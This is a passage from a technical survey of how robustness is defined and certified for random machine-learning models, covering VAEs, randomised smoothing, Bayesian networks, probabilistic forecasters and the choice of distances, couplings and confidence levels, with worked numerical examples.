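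The word "margin" has at least three meanings. In work on VAEs it usually means an input distance, but Camuto and colleagues also call r an "output margin" when they state their main theorem. In work on classifiers it can mean a gap between scores. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier robust with margin μ and radius r if the predicted class is at least μ more probable than any other for every input perturbation up to length r.

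Some papers also attach a probability to the certificate itself. Kumar and Goldstein compute their bounds from random samples and set the chance that a bound is valid at 99%. This confidence level concerns only the samples used to compute the certificate, while the probability level ε concerns the model's random output each time it runs. A certificate for a random model can involve both.

| Source | Input distance | Output tolerance | Probability | Easy to misread |
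|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | R | r | ε | ε is not a distance |
| Camuto and colleagues | R | r | 0.5, or m in general | "margin" is R, "output margin" is r |
| Cohen and colleagues | R | none, the class must stay the same | p, for each class | ε is the random noise added to the input |
| Zhang and Frank | R | ε | none | ε is an output distance |
| Kumar and Goldstein | ε₁ | ε₂ | 1/2, in the definition of R | R is an output distance |
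| Chiang and colleagues | ε | a lower and an upper limit | p, a percentile of the outputs | ε is an input distance |
| Rekavandi and colleagues | ε with subscript x | ε with subscript y | P | ε is a distance on both sides |
| Bai and colleagues | r, or ε for an attack | none, the class must stay the same | μ, a gap between class probabilities | "margin" is μ, and r is an input distance |

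## How should two random outputs be compared?

The definition of (r, ε)-robustness compares two random outputs, f(x + δ) and f(x). A model determines the distribution of each, but the probability that they lie within r of each other also depends on how they vary together. The one-dimensional example, f(x) = 2x + 0.1η, had a margin of 0.16 at r = 0.5 and ε = 0.9 because we gave each run its own draw of η. If both runs used the same draw, the noise would cancel and the margin would be 0.25 for the same model.

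A pairing, or coupling, is a rule that links the two draws. The general definition by Camuto and colleagues does not specify the pairing, so it does not give a definite probability until someone chooses a pairing.

### Four comparisons and their margins

Barrett and colleagues compare two sampled reconstructions, one from the altered input and one from the original. Their theorem is most naturally read as treating the two draws as independent. The example so far has done the same, so the noise of both runs counts against the model, and the margin is 0.159.

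Camuto and colleagues measure the output change from the reconstruction decoded from the mean code, which corresponds to 2x in the example. This central comparison includes only the attacked run's noise, so the standard deviation of the output change falls from 0.141 to 0.1 and the margin rises to (0.5 − 0.128)/2 = 0.186.

With shared noise, both runs use the same η, so the output changes by exactly 2δ. This change is within the tolerance on every run when δ is at most 0.25 and on none when δ is larger, so the margin is 0.25 at any probability level.

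We can also ask for the best possible pairing, the one that makes it most probable that the two outputs lie within r of each other. Nobody runs a model this way, but the resulting probability has a useful meaning. Suppose that 2δ is slightly more than 0.5. Shared noise then fails every time, always by the same small amount. A better pairing lets most runs succeed and a few fail badly:

1. Slide the distribution of the attacked output back by 0.5. Its centre is now only d = 2δ − 0.5 away from the centre of the original distribution.
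2. Two normal distributions with standard deviation s and centres d apart share a fraction 2Φ(−d/(2s)) of their probability.
3. Within this overlap, pair each original output y with the attacked output y + 0.5. These pairs are exactly at the tolerance, so they pass. Pair the rest in any way.

With s = 0.1, the overlap stays above 0.9 until d reaches 0.025. That gives a margin of (0.5 + 0.025)/2, or 0.263.

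These differences grow with the standard deviation of the noise. The following table varies that standard deviation while keeping r = 0.5 and ε = 0.9.

| Noise s | Independent | Central | Shared | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 0.25 | 0.31 |

### The noise floor

In the two entries marked "none", the model's own noise breaks the tolerance even without an attack. How much noise the tolerance allows depends on the pairing. At r = 0.5 and ε = 0.9, s can be at most 0.215 with independent draws and 0.304 with the central comparison. Shared noise and the best pairing put no limit on s, because at δ = 0 they pair every output with itself.

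Under the best pairing, extra noise even enlarges the margin. At s = 10 the margin is 1.5, six times that of the noiseless model, yet the output is typically off by several units and useless for most purposes. A classifier that always returns the same class has the same problem. Independent draws penalise the noise directly, but the best pairing does not, so anyone who reports a best-pairing margin should also report the model's accuracy.

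The floor is much higher when many numbers are noisy. Take a VAE with a 20-number code, the size Camuto and colleagues used for handwritten digits. Suppose the encoder adds noise of 0.1 to each number and the decoder preserves distances. Without any attack, 80% of reconstructions lie within 0.5 of the central one, but two independent reconstructions lie within 0.5 of each other only 10% of the time. A user who checks r = 0.5 at the usual level of ε = 0.5 would therefore pass this model if they compared reconstructions with the central one, but fail it if they compared two independent reconstructions.

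The same example also tests the condition r > √(2V), where V is the sum of the output variances. For one noisy number, the exact threshold in the central comparison is the median distance from the centre, 0.674s, which is less than half of the formula's 1.41s. For the 20-number code, the exact threshold in the central comparison is 0.44 and the formula gives 0.63. The formula is much closer to the exact threshold for comparing two independent reconstructions, 0.62, although it was not meant for that comparison. This is because 2V is the average squared distance between two independent draws, and with many noisy numbers most distances are close to the square root of that average.

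Barrett and colleagues' certificate contains a noise floor of its own. When the encoder noise is the same for every input, the simpler of their two formulas gives a margin only if

4‖s‖² ≤ (1 − ε)(r/a)²,

where ‖s‖ is the length of the list of encoder standard deviations and a is the decoder's Lipschitz constant. We can treat the one-dimensional example as a VAE with a one-number code and a decoder that changes nothing, so a = 1. The left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.025, so the formula gives no margin, although the true margin with independent draws is 0.16. (Their other formula needs a code of at least two numbers.)

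Part of the gap comes from the factor 4. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2s². The variance reaches its maximum of 4s² only if the second draw is the exact opposite of the first, η′ = −η. Because the formula uses this maximum, any margin it gives is valid however the two draws depend on each other.

### What a fixed reference leaves out

The central comparison suits a system that keeps one clean output as a reference, such as a stored reconstruction for checking new ones. It is less informative about the distance between two ordinary runs. If the original and attacked outputs each land within r of the reference with probability above ε, they lie within 2r of each other with probability above 2ε − 1, even if the two outputs are dependent. At r = 0.5 and ε = 0.9, the distance is at most 1.0 with probability above 0.8. At ε = 0.5, the level that Camuto and colleagues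 use, 2ε − 1 is zero, so the bound is uninformative.

The reference can also be an unusual output. In the 20-number example, only about one reconstruction in 20,000 lies within 0.2 of the central one, because the 20 noise values are very rarely all small at once. Users who see only sampled reconstructions may not care about distance from the central one.

Comparing independent draws is suitable when users see separate runs and want them to agree. For example, if an archive reconstructs a photograph each time someone opens it, two readers will compare independent outputs, and it makes no difference to them whether the attacker or the model's own noise caused a discrepancy.

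### Shared noise depends on how the model is written

Generating both outputs with the same noise separates the attacker's effect from the model's own variation. This suits programs that reuse a fixed random seed and engineers who want to know how much damage a perturbation does by itself.

Its weakness is that the answer can change when the model's behaviour does not. If the example is rewritten to add 0.1η when x is negative and subtract 0.1η otherwise, the output has the same distribution as before at every input, because η is symmetric. Nobody could tell the two versions apart from separate outputs. But for an input just below zero, a small positive perturbation flips the sign of the noise. The output then changes by 2δ − 0.2η instead of 2δ, and the shared-noise margin at ε = 0.9 falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

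A shared-noise margin is thus a property of the code, including the way it uses its random numbers. The independent, central and best-pairing margins are the same for both versions. (For a VAE, the central comparison also needs access to the mean code.)

### The best pairing compares two distributions

The best pairing seems to require a search over every possible link between two random outputs. A theorem that Volker Strassen proved in 1965 removes the search. Take any set A of outputs, and let Aʳ be the set of all points within r of A. If f(x) lands in A and the output change is at most r, then f(x + δ) must land in Aʳ. For every pairing, therefore,

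P(change > r) ≥ P(f(x) ∈ A) − P(f(x + δ) ∈ Aʳ).

Each set A gives one such lower limit on the failure probability. Strassen's theorem states that the best pairing reaches the highest of these limits. The largest achievable r-robustness probability is therefore

1 − max over A of [P(f(x) ∈ A) − P(f(x + δ) ∈ Aʳ)].

This expression contains the distributions of f(x) and f(x + δ) but no pairing, so (r, ε)-robustness with the best pairing compares two distributions.

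We can use it to confirm the margin of 0.263. For a positive δ, let A contain every output up to some point a, so that Aʳ contains every output up to a + 0.5. The bracket then compares the original distribution with the attacked one shifted back by 0.5. It is largest when a is halfway between the two centres, where it equals 2Φ(d/(2s)) − 1. This equals the probability outside the overlap in the construction above, so no pairing can do better.

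The theorem also implies that, for every perturbation within the margin and every set A, the attacked output lands within r of A with probability at least P(A) − (1 − ε), where P(A) is the probability that the original output lands in A. Suppose an age estimator has a best-pairing margin for r = 2.5 years and ε = 0.9, and that 97% of its estimates for an unaltered photograph are at most 30. After any attack within the margin, at least 87% of its estimates are at most 32.5. This guarantee suits users who care how often each kind of output occurs, such as a planner who estimates frequencies from many forecasts, but it does not ensure that any two particular runs will agree.

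A margin that holds for independent draws or shared noise also holds for the best pairing, since the best pairing does at least as well as either. The reverse is not always true, as the table shows.

The Prokhorov distance is an older measure of the same kind from statistics. It is essentially the smallest number ζ for which some pairing keeps the outputs within ζ of each other except with probability ζ. In the example with δ = 0.1, it is 0.16. Using one number for both a distance and a probability makes the result depend on the units, so measuring age in months instead of years would change it. Keeping r and ε separate avoids this.

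### Total variation, the case of no tolerance

If r = 0, then Aʳ is A, and the bracket in Strassen's formula becomes the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. The largest such difference is the total variation distance. Equivalently, it is the smallest probability, over all pairings, that the two outputs differ.

In the example, this version has a margin of 0.013 at ε = 0.9. Independent draws gave no margin at r = 0, but the best pairing can make the two outputs equal wherever their distributions overlap. At r = 0.5, the best-pairing margin is the shared-noise margin of 0.25 plus this 0.013.

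*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) uses such distances to define robustness for randomised classifiers, which add noise and then output one random class. The definition fixes a measure D of the difference between distributions, a perturbation size and a limit t. A classifier is robust if the share of inputs for which some perturbation of at most that size pushes D above t is no more than γ. (The paper writes ε for the limit t, which is not a probability level.) *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) drops γ and requires D to stay within t at every input.

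When distance is measured by total variation, the 2021 definition limits how much an attack can reduce accuracy. A wrong answer is an event, and no event's probability can change by more than t, so the error rate can't rise by more than t either. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and t = 0.05, an attacker can raise the error rate to at most 15%.

The 2019 paper has a weaker version of this result. It bounds the loss by t plus the average probability that two independent runs on the same unaltered input disagree. For a classifier that outputs each of two classes half the time, that probability is 0.5, so the bound is at least 0.5 even without an attack. This is the same noise floor as before, and it again comes from comparing an attacked prediction with an independent clean one. The later proof doesn't need the extra term because it compares the two output distributions.

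Classifiers that add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input have a known t. For a perturbation of length d, the total variation distance between the two noisy inputs is

2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1,

and nothing that happens afterwards can increase it. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. For total variation we can see it from the pairing: whenever the two noisy inputs coincide, the network returns the same output for both. The guarantee therefore holds for any network, and it carries over to continuous outputs. If we fed the output of the one-dimensional example into a decoder, however erratic, the margin of 0.013 would survive.

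On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the 2021 paper reports an accuracy above 82% without attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations up to length 0.5, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. We can roughly check the 45% using the 2019 experiments, where σ = 0.5 gave an accuracy of 82.4%. Under the formula, accuracy can fall by at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or 38 percentage points, which leaves 44%. Pinot and colleagues consider the guarantees insufficient for perturbations longer than 0.5, or 0.3 on the harder CIFAR-100.

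Pinot and colleagues also attacked their classifiers in the 2019 paper. The attacker knew the noise distribution and averaged over 80 noise draws at each step. A strong attack that seeks small Euclidean perturbations cut the accuracy of the noiseless network from 95.8% to 3.4%, and that of the network with σ = 0.5 from 82.4% to 52.3%. At σ = 0.32, the noisy network was about as accurate as an adversarially trained one on clean images (87.6% against 87.3%) and did somewhat better under a similar attack (51.2% against 46.8%). Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many more draws would weaken these results, so only the proved bounds hold against a stronger attacker.

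Total variation can also certify the most probable class, which stays the same if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2t. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this gives a certified radius of 0.33, while the half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.58. The half-space radius is larger because the argument uses the fact that an event with probability 0.99 loses less probability over a short shift than one with probability 0.5, whereas total variation applies the same limit to every event.

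### Rényi divergence

Pinot and colleagues prefer a second measure for much of their theory, the Rényi divergence. If the two distributions have densities g and g′, the divergence of order β is

(1/(β − 1)) log ∫ g′(y) (g(y)/g′(y))^β dy.

The Rényi divergence of order β is large when the first distribution gives high density to outputs that are rare under the second. As β approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio. As β grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

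The 2019 paper names three criteria for choosing a measure: it should fit the task, imply robustness under other measures, and be easy to compute. Total variation fits classification best but is hard to compute in general. A small Rényi divergence implies a small total variation distance, and it has simple formulas for many kinds of noise. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length d, it is βd²/(2σ²). (The 2021 theorem prints σ in place of σ², but its proof gives σ².)

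The resulting limit on lost accuracy is

1 − e^(−t) × E[e^(−H)],

where H is the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads its answers, and E averages over the inputs. The proof again compares independent draws, so this limit has a noise floor too. For a classifier split evenly between two classes, H = log 2 and the limit is 0.5 at t = 0. The formula is most useful for confident classifiers and short perturbations. If H is close to zero, the limit grows with d², whereas the total variation limit grows with d and is larger when d is small.

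Neither measure suits a continuous output whose size matters. Both depend on how much the distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. For the noiseless model f(x) = 2x, a change of 0.0001 in the output gives a total variation distance of 1 and an infinite Rényi divergence, so requiring either to be small would again force the output to stay constant. With noise, both measure the change relative to the size of the noise. An output shift of 0.2 gives a total variation distance of 0.68 when s = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 when s = 0.01, although a user may find the shift equally harmless in both cases. The 2019 paper itself associates these all-or-nothing comparisons with classification, not regression.

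### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between the two outputs over all pairings, so it accounts for how far outputs move. In the example it is 2|δ| whatever the noise, because pairing outputs with the same noise puts every pair that far apart, and no other pairing has a smaller average. It has no noise floor, and a limit of 0.5 on the distance gives a margin of 0.25.

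*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance to define robustness for models that forecast a distribution for each future time step. A forecaster is robust if, for every input change below a set size, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new forecasts stays below a limit ε at each step.

One reason to use the Wasserstein distance is that an attacker might target the average of some quantity that depends on the forecast, such as the price of an option. If that quantity has Lipschitz constant L, the attacker can shift its average by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. The other reason is that forecasters usually report quantiles, such as the level that demand will stay below with 90% probability. When the output is a single number, the Wasserstein distance equals the gap between the old and new quantiles, averaged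 over all probability levels.

They obtain a certificate by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the past observations before each forecast. The shift bound for Gaussian noise limits how fast the probability of staying below any threshold can change, and adding up these limits over all thresholds bounds the Wasserstein distance. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation τ, the distance grows by at most τ/σ per unit of a small perturbation. In the one-dimensional example, the true rate is 2. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed output has a standard deviation of 0.224, so the bound is 2.24. With σ = 0.5, the bound is 2.01.

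Yoon and colleagues attacked a standard neural forecaster on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and a collection of daily series. They measured only the error of its point forecasts, a narrower test than the definition implies. In most cases smoothing reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks, though it sometimes increased the error slightly under weak ones. Training on noisy data reduced the error at every attack strength, but unlike smoothing, it doesn't provide a certificate.

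A definition that compares outputs separately at each time step can miss a change in how the steps are related. Suppose a model forecasts that a shop will sell either 0 or 10 units each day, with equal probability. The weekend total is 0 or 20 if the two days always match, and 10 if they always differ. An attack that changed the first forecast into the second would leave each day's distribution unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance at each step would be zero. A shop that orders stock for the whole weekend would need to compare the joint distributions of both days.

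An average distance and a probability level also treat rare, large errors differently. Suppose an attack leaves 95% of the outputs unchanged and moves the other 5% by 1,000. The best pairing keeps the change within 0.5 with probability 0.95, so the model passes at ε = 0.9, but the Wasserstein distance is 50. The average is the better measure when each error does harm in proportion to its size, and the probability is better when users discard obvious failures.

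A Wasserstein bound can be converted into a probability bound, but the result is weak. If the average distance is at most w, Markov's inequality guarantees a pairing that keeps the outputs within r with probability at least 1 − w/r. For r = 0.5 and ε = 0.9, w must be below 0.05, which gives the example a margin of 0.025 instead of 0.263. A probability bound can be converted into a Wasserstein bound only if the outputs are bounded. For images with 784 pixels and brightness between 0 and 1, two outputs can be up to 28 apart, so a total variation distance of 0.1 guarantees only that the Wasserstein distance is at most 2.8.

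## What is the probability taken over, and when does the attacker choose?

In (r, ε)-robustness, ε is a probability over the model's own random draws. Other papers use "probabilistic robustness" for guarantees where the probability is over something else, such as the network's weights, the perturbation or the samples used to compute the certificate. A 99% guarantee means something different in each case, and not all of these guarantees hold against an attacker.

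The table gives one definition of each. P is always a probability over the quantity in the left-hand column, f(x; w) is the output of a network with weights w, and S is a set of acceptable outputs.

| What is random | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own draws | for every ‖δ‖ < R, P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ε | Whichever short perturbation the attacker picks, the output probably stays within tolerance |
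| The weights w | P(for every ‖δ‖ < R, f(x + δ; w) is in S) ≥ p | A randomly drawn network probably gives acceptable outputs under every short perturbation |
| The perturbation δ | P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ε | Most perturbations of a given kind keep the output within tolerance |
| The samples behind a certificate | P(the procedure issues a false certificate) ≤ α | The procedure is rarely wrong |

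### The order of the choice and the draw

The definitions for model noise and for random weights put "for every" in different places. With model noise, it is outside the probability, so the attacker chooses a perturbation before the model draws its noise. With random weights, it is inside the probability, so the weights are drawn first and must be safe against every perturbation, including the one an attacker would pick after seeing them.

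An artificial example shows how much the attacker's timing can matter. Suppose the input has two coordinates, so every perturbation points in some direction. On each run the model draws an angle uniformly at random between 0 and 360 degrees, and its output leaves the tolerance exactly when the perturbation points within 5 degrees of that angle. The bad directions cover 10 degrees out of 360, so a perturbation fixed in advance succeeds on 2.8% of runs. The model is therefore (r, 0.97)-robust to every perturbation, however large. But an attacker who sees the angle first can choose a perturbation in that direction and succeed every time, so the probability that a run is safe against every perturbation is zero.

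"Probably, fine for every perturbation" is thus the stronger statement. It implies "for every perturbation, probably fine", because a draw that is safe against all perturbations is safe against each one:

P(safe against every δ) ≤ the smallest value, over all δ, of P(safe against δ).

The reverse holds only in a weak form. If the attacker can choose from only k perturbations and each succeeds with probability at most q, then the probability that at least one of them would succeed is at most kq. In the example, 36 perturbations spaced 10 degrees apart cover the whole circle, and the bound is 36 × 2.8%, or about 100%.

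In other models, seeing the noise helps the attacker less. Take f(x) = 2x + 0.1η again, with independent draws η and η′ for the two runs. An attacker who knows both draws can choose the sign of δ that pushes the output further in the direction the noise already moved it, so the size of the change is 2|δ| + 0.1|η′ − η|. At r = 0.5 and ε = 0.9, the margin falls from 0.16 to 0.13. With shared noise, the change is 2δ on every run, so seeing the noise doesn't help.

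Camuto and colleagues and Barrett and colleagues both assume, for their input margins, that the attacker chooses an input before the model draws its random numbers. That assumption fails if a program restarts its random number generator from a seed that the attacker knows.

### Networks with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and drawing one set of weights gives an ordinary deterministic network. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) define probabilistic safety as the probability, over this draw, that the network maps every input in a region T to an output in a safe set S. To study attacks, they let T be the neighbourhood of a test input and S a set of outputs around the model's prediction. They assume no distribution over the inputs, so the guarantee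 covers the worst perturbation in T.

This suits a system that draws one network and then keeps it. If probabilistic safety is 0.95, 5% of draws produce a network whose output an attacker can push out of S, even with a copy of the weights. If the system draws new weights for each run, then by the inequality above, an attacker who chooses the input before the weights are drawn succeeds on at most 5% of runs.

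Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a realistic network, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound:

1. Draw a set of weights and put a small box around it, so that each weight can vary within an interval.
2. Pass the intervals for the weights and for the inputs in T through the network, layer by layer. The result is a range that contains every possible output.
3. If this range lies inside S, every network in the box is safe, so keep the box. Otherwise discard it.
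4. Repeat, merge any boxes that overlap, and add up the probabilities of the boxes that remain.

The total is a lower bound on the true probability, since a discarded box may contain safe networks. The bound holds with certainty, even though the procedure draws random weights, because the draws only determine where it looks for safe boxes.

They tried the method on a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. For four properties, such as "climb" remaining the top advice throughout a region of inputs, the lower bounds were between 0.970 and 0.9999. On handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units had a bound above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. However, the perturbations for the two-layer networks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness step.

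Many systems average the outputs of a Bayesian network over its weights instead of using a single draw. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish probabilistic safety, which they rename "probabilistic robustness", from decision robustness, which holds if the averaged prediction stays in S for every input in T. Averaging removes the random draw, so a model is either decision-robust or not. For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, they proved that the average probability of the correct class stays at least 0.81 when each pixel changes by up to 2/255.

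A model's average output can be robust even when its probabilistic safety is zero. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and a perturbation raises the output by 1 in half of the networks and lowers it by 1 in the rest. No network is safe, so the probabilistic safety is zero, but this perturbation doesn't change the average output.

### Random perturbations

Some disturbances don't come from an attacker. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives the examples of background vibration and temperature drift in a camera. A user may care more about how often such disturbances cause errors than about whether a harmful one exists. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that training against the worst perturbation overcompensates for rare events, and aims instead for correct classification under most random perturbations.

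Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, certify this kind of robustness for classifiers. They draw N noisy copies of an input and check that the true class scores at least as high as a chosen wrong class on all of them. If every copy passes, they certify that the failure rate is at most q. Their theorem keeps the chance of a false certificate below α as long as

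N ≥ (2/q)(log(1/α) + 1).

For q = 1% and α = 0.00001, this means 2,503 samples, whatever the size of the network. Sampling works because if the failure rate were above 1%, the chance that N copies all pass would be below 0.99ᴺ. That bound drops to 0.00001 at N = 1,146, so the theorem's sample count is higher than necessary.

On one family of digit classifiers, one method's certified radii for random noise were about 7 to 44 times as large as those of an earlier method, whose radii were close to the worst-case ones. The larger radii don't protect against an attacker, because random changes tend to cancel while an attacker can make them add up. Suppose a model sums 784 pixel values and divides by 28, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If each pixel randomly goes up or down by 0.1, the output change has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds 0.3 less than 0.3% of the time. An attacker who raises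 every pixel by 0.1 changes the output by 2.8 with a perturbation of the same Euclidean length.

Randomised smoothing also starts from a model's behaviour under random noise, but the shift bound extends its guarantee to the worst perturbation within the certified radius.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify language models against random typos, markup and formatting changes that leave a prompt's meaning intact. If a prompt has a certificate, the model classifies a random variant of it correctly with probability at least 0.9. The proof assumes that the perturbations are spread out enough that no region inside a bounding box has more than a fixed multiple of its probability under a uniform distribution. An attacker who always uses the same perturbation breaks this assumption, because that single point then has probability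 1 even though its probability under the uniform distribution is zero. Zhou and colleagues state that their perturbations are not adversarial.

They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On average, 8–9% of prompts qualified for a certificate under formatting changes and 9–32% under text changes, depending on the model. They then corrected each model's scores for the average shift that the perturbations cause. This raised the shares to 17–56% and 14–64%, respectively, but usually reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts. In tests, accuracy on variants of the certified prompts was close to 100%.

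A guarantee for random perturbations is useful only if it is tighter than the worst-case bound. One of the paper's simpler formulas, which limits the output change of a function with a known Lipschitz constant, is never tighter than that bound. For the pixel model at a probability of 0.9, it gives a limit of 6.9, but even an attacker can't change the output by more than 2.8. The paper's alternative formula uses the variance of the output change and gives 0.32.

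### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can't see the noise may still be able to send the same input repeatedly. If a perturbation succeeds on 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that 100 runs all stay within tolerance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

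To keep the chance of any success in 100 runs below 10%, the success rate per run has to be about 0.1%, so ε has to be about 0.999. In the one-dimensional example with r = 0.5 and two fresh draws for each attempt, this cuts the margin from 0.16 to 0.03. The stricter level makes sense when an attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one success, as when someone tries to get a banned image past a filter. If the harm grows with the number of successful attacks, the rate per run is the better measure.

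An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an input if the classifier uses the same noise for every prediction. Lucas and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10 images, comparing smoothed classifiers that draw fresh noise each time with versions that always use the same noise. Accuracy stayed level with fixed noise but fell with fresh noise as the number of attempts grew, even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies.

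But an attacker who learns the fixed noise can tailor a perturbation to it. The smoothing certificate doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the vote over all possible noise, not over 100 particular noisy copies. An attacker who doesn't know the fixed noise can still exploit it by trying different perturbations. In the angle example, trying 36 directions spaced 10 degrees apart is certain to succeed against a fixed angle, but succeeds with probability 64% if the model draws a new angle each time.

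In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, fixing the noise weakened some defences more than others. For smoothed classifiers, accuracy under a gradient attack was about the same with fixed and fresh noise once each prediction used around five noisy copies of the input. For DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when alternating between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, although fixing the noise to one pattern lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 21 percentage points.

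### What a confidence level means

In randomised smoothing, a false certificate can arise only if the samples lead the procedure to overestimate the probability of the top class. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) explains that the usual confidence level of 99.9% limits how often this happens over many uses of the procedure, but guarantees nothing about an individual certificate once it has been issued. By then, the certificate is either true or false. Among 500 independent certificates at this level, the expected number of false ones is at most 0.5, and the chance of at least one is at most about 39%.

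A user can raise the confidence level by drawing more samples, but this doesn't make the model's own failures rarer. Voráček points out that a user who gets an inconclusive result also can't just draw more samples and test again at the same level, because each test adds its own chance of error. Anderson and Sojoudi's search for the largest radius repeats their test at every step, so with α = 0.00001, twenty steps could raise the chance of a false certificate to 0.0002, which is still small.

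For a random model whose margin R comes from samples, the full guarantee contains two probabilities:

P(for every ‖δ‖ < R, P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ε) ≥ 1 − α.

The outer probability is over the samples used to compute the certificate, and the inner one is over the model's own random draws. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.9, r = 0.5 and R = 0.1, we can be 99.9% confident that every perturbation shorter than 0.1 keeps the output change within 0.5 on more than 90% of runs. The 99.9% confidence covers all these perturbations at once, so if the certificate is true, an attacker gains nothing by seeing the samples. The 90% applies to each perturbation separately and assumes it is fixed before the model makes its draws, so an attacker who sees the draws first may still gain.

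Such statements are hard to read, and those about random perturbations can be even harder. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object to guarantees that nest three probabilities: over test inputs, over the samples and over the perturbations. They add that each extra threshold needs its own justification.

Some certificates hold with certainty, so they need no confidence level. These include Lipschitz bounds and the bounds of Wicker and colleagues, who argue that bounds with a chance of error may not be enough where safety is critical.

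Any confidence level also assumes that the samples come from the stated distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with one bit in every 64 inside a random number generator. This made smoothing's robustness estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the change.

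## How large is the margin of a trained variational autoencoder?

Nobody can compute the largest input margin of a realistic VAE exactly, because that would require finding the worst of infinitely many perturbations. Camuto and colleagues instead derive an approximate lower bound from the encoder's behaviour at a single input, and use attacks to search for perturbations that push the reconstruction outside the tolerance. The size of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the margin. Both methods use the central comparison, with the mean code's reconstruction as the reference.

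### From the code's noise back to the input

The bound applies the Gaussian shift argument to codes instead of inputs:

1. Draw many codes for the unaltered input and decode them. Let p be the probability, estimated from these samples, that a reconstruction lands within r of the central one. The theorem requires p to exceed 0.5.
2. Call a code safe if it decodes to a picture within r of the central reconstruction. The safe codes form a fixed region of the latent space, and the noise around μ(x) lands in that region with probability p.
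3. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from μ(x) to μ(x + δ). The proof allows for the worst possible decoder, whose safe region is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to the code dimension that has the least noise. If s_min is the smallest encoder standard deviation, the probability of a safe code stays above 0.5 as long as the centre moves by less than s_min × Φ⁻¹(p).
4. The Jacobian J of the encoder mean lists how fast each number in the mean code changes with each input value. A small perturbation moves the mean code by about Jδ. The length of this shift is at most ‖J‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
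5. Dividing the safe distance in the latent space by ‖J‖ gives a safe distance in the input space.

The result is

R ≥ s_min × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖,

plus an error term that becomes negligible for small perturbations. For a probability level other than 0.5, the same argument gives Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ε) in place of Φ⁻¹(p). (One inequality in the printed proof, which links the two perturbation lengths, points the wrong way, but the theorem has the right direction.)

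Suppose a hypothetical VAE has two input values and a two-number code. The first input value changes only the first code number, at a rate of 3, and the second changes only the second, at a rate of 4, so ‖J‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5. The encoder's standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, and 98% of unattacked reconstructions land within r. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05, the mean code can safely move by 0.1 × 2.05 = 0.205, using the smaller standard deviation. The bound on the margin is therefore 0.205/5 = 0.041. At ε = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.015.

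The formula is looser than it needs to be. No perturbation of length 1 moves this mean code by more than 4, so we could divide by 4 instead of the Frobenius norm of 5 and get 0.051. We could also measure each movement against the noise in its own dimension. The first input value then moves the code by 3/0.1 = 30 standard deviations per unit and the second by 4/0.2 = 20, which gives a bound of 2.05/30, or 0.068. The Frobenius norm can overstate the largest movement by more when the code is longer, by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5, for a code of 20 numbers.

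### Why the bound is not a full certificate

The derivation assumes that a perturbation changes only the mean of the code. In a standard VAE it also changes the standard deviation s(x), which violates the shift argument's requirement that the noise have the same shape before and after the attack. Suppose a one-dimensional code is safe within 0.5 of its mean. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 99% of codes are safe. If an attack raised the standard deviation to 1 without moving the mean, only 38% would be safe.

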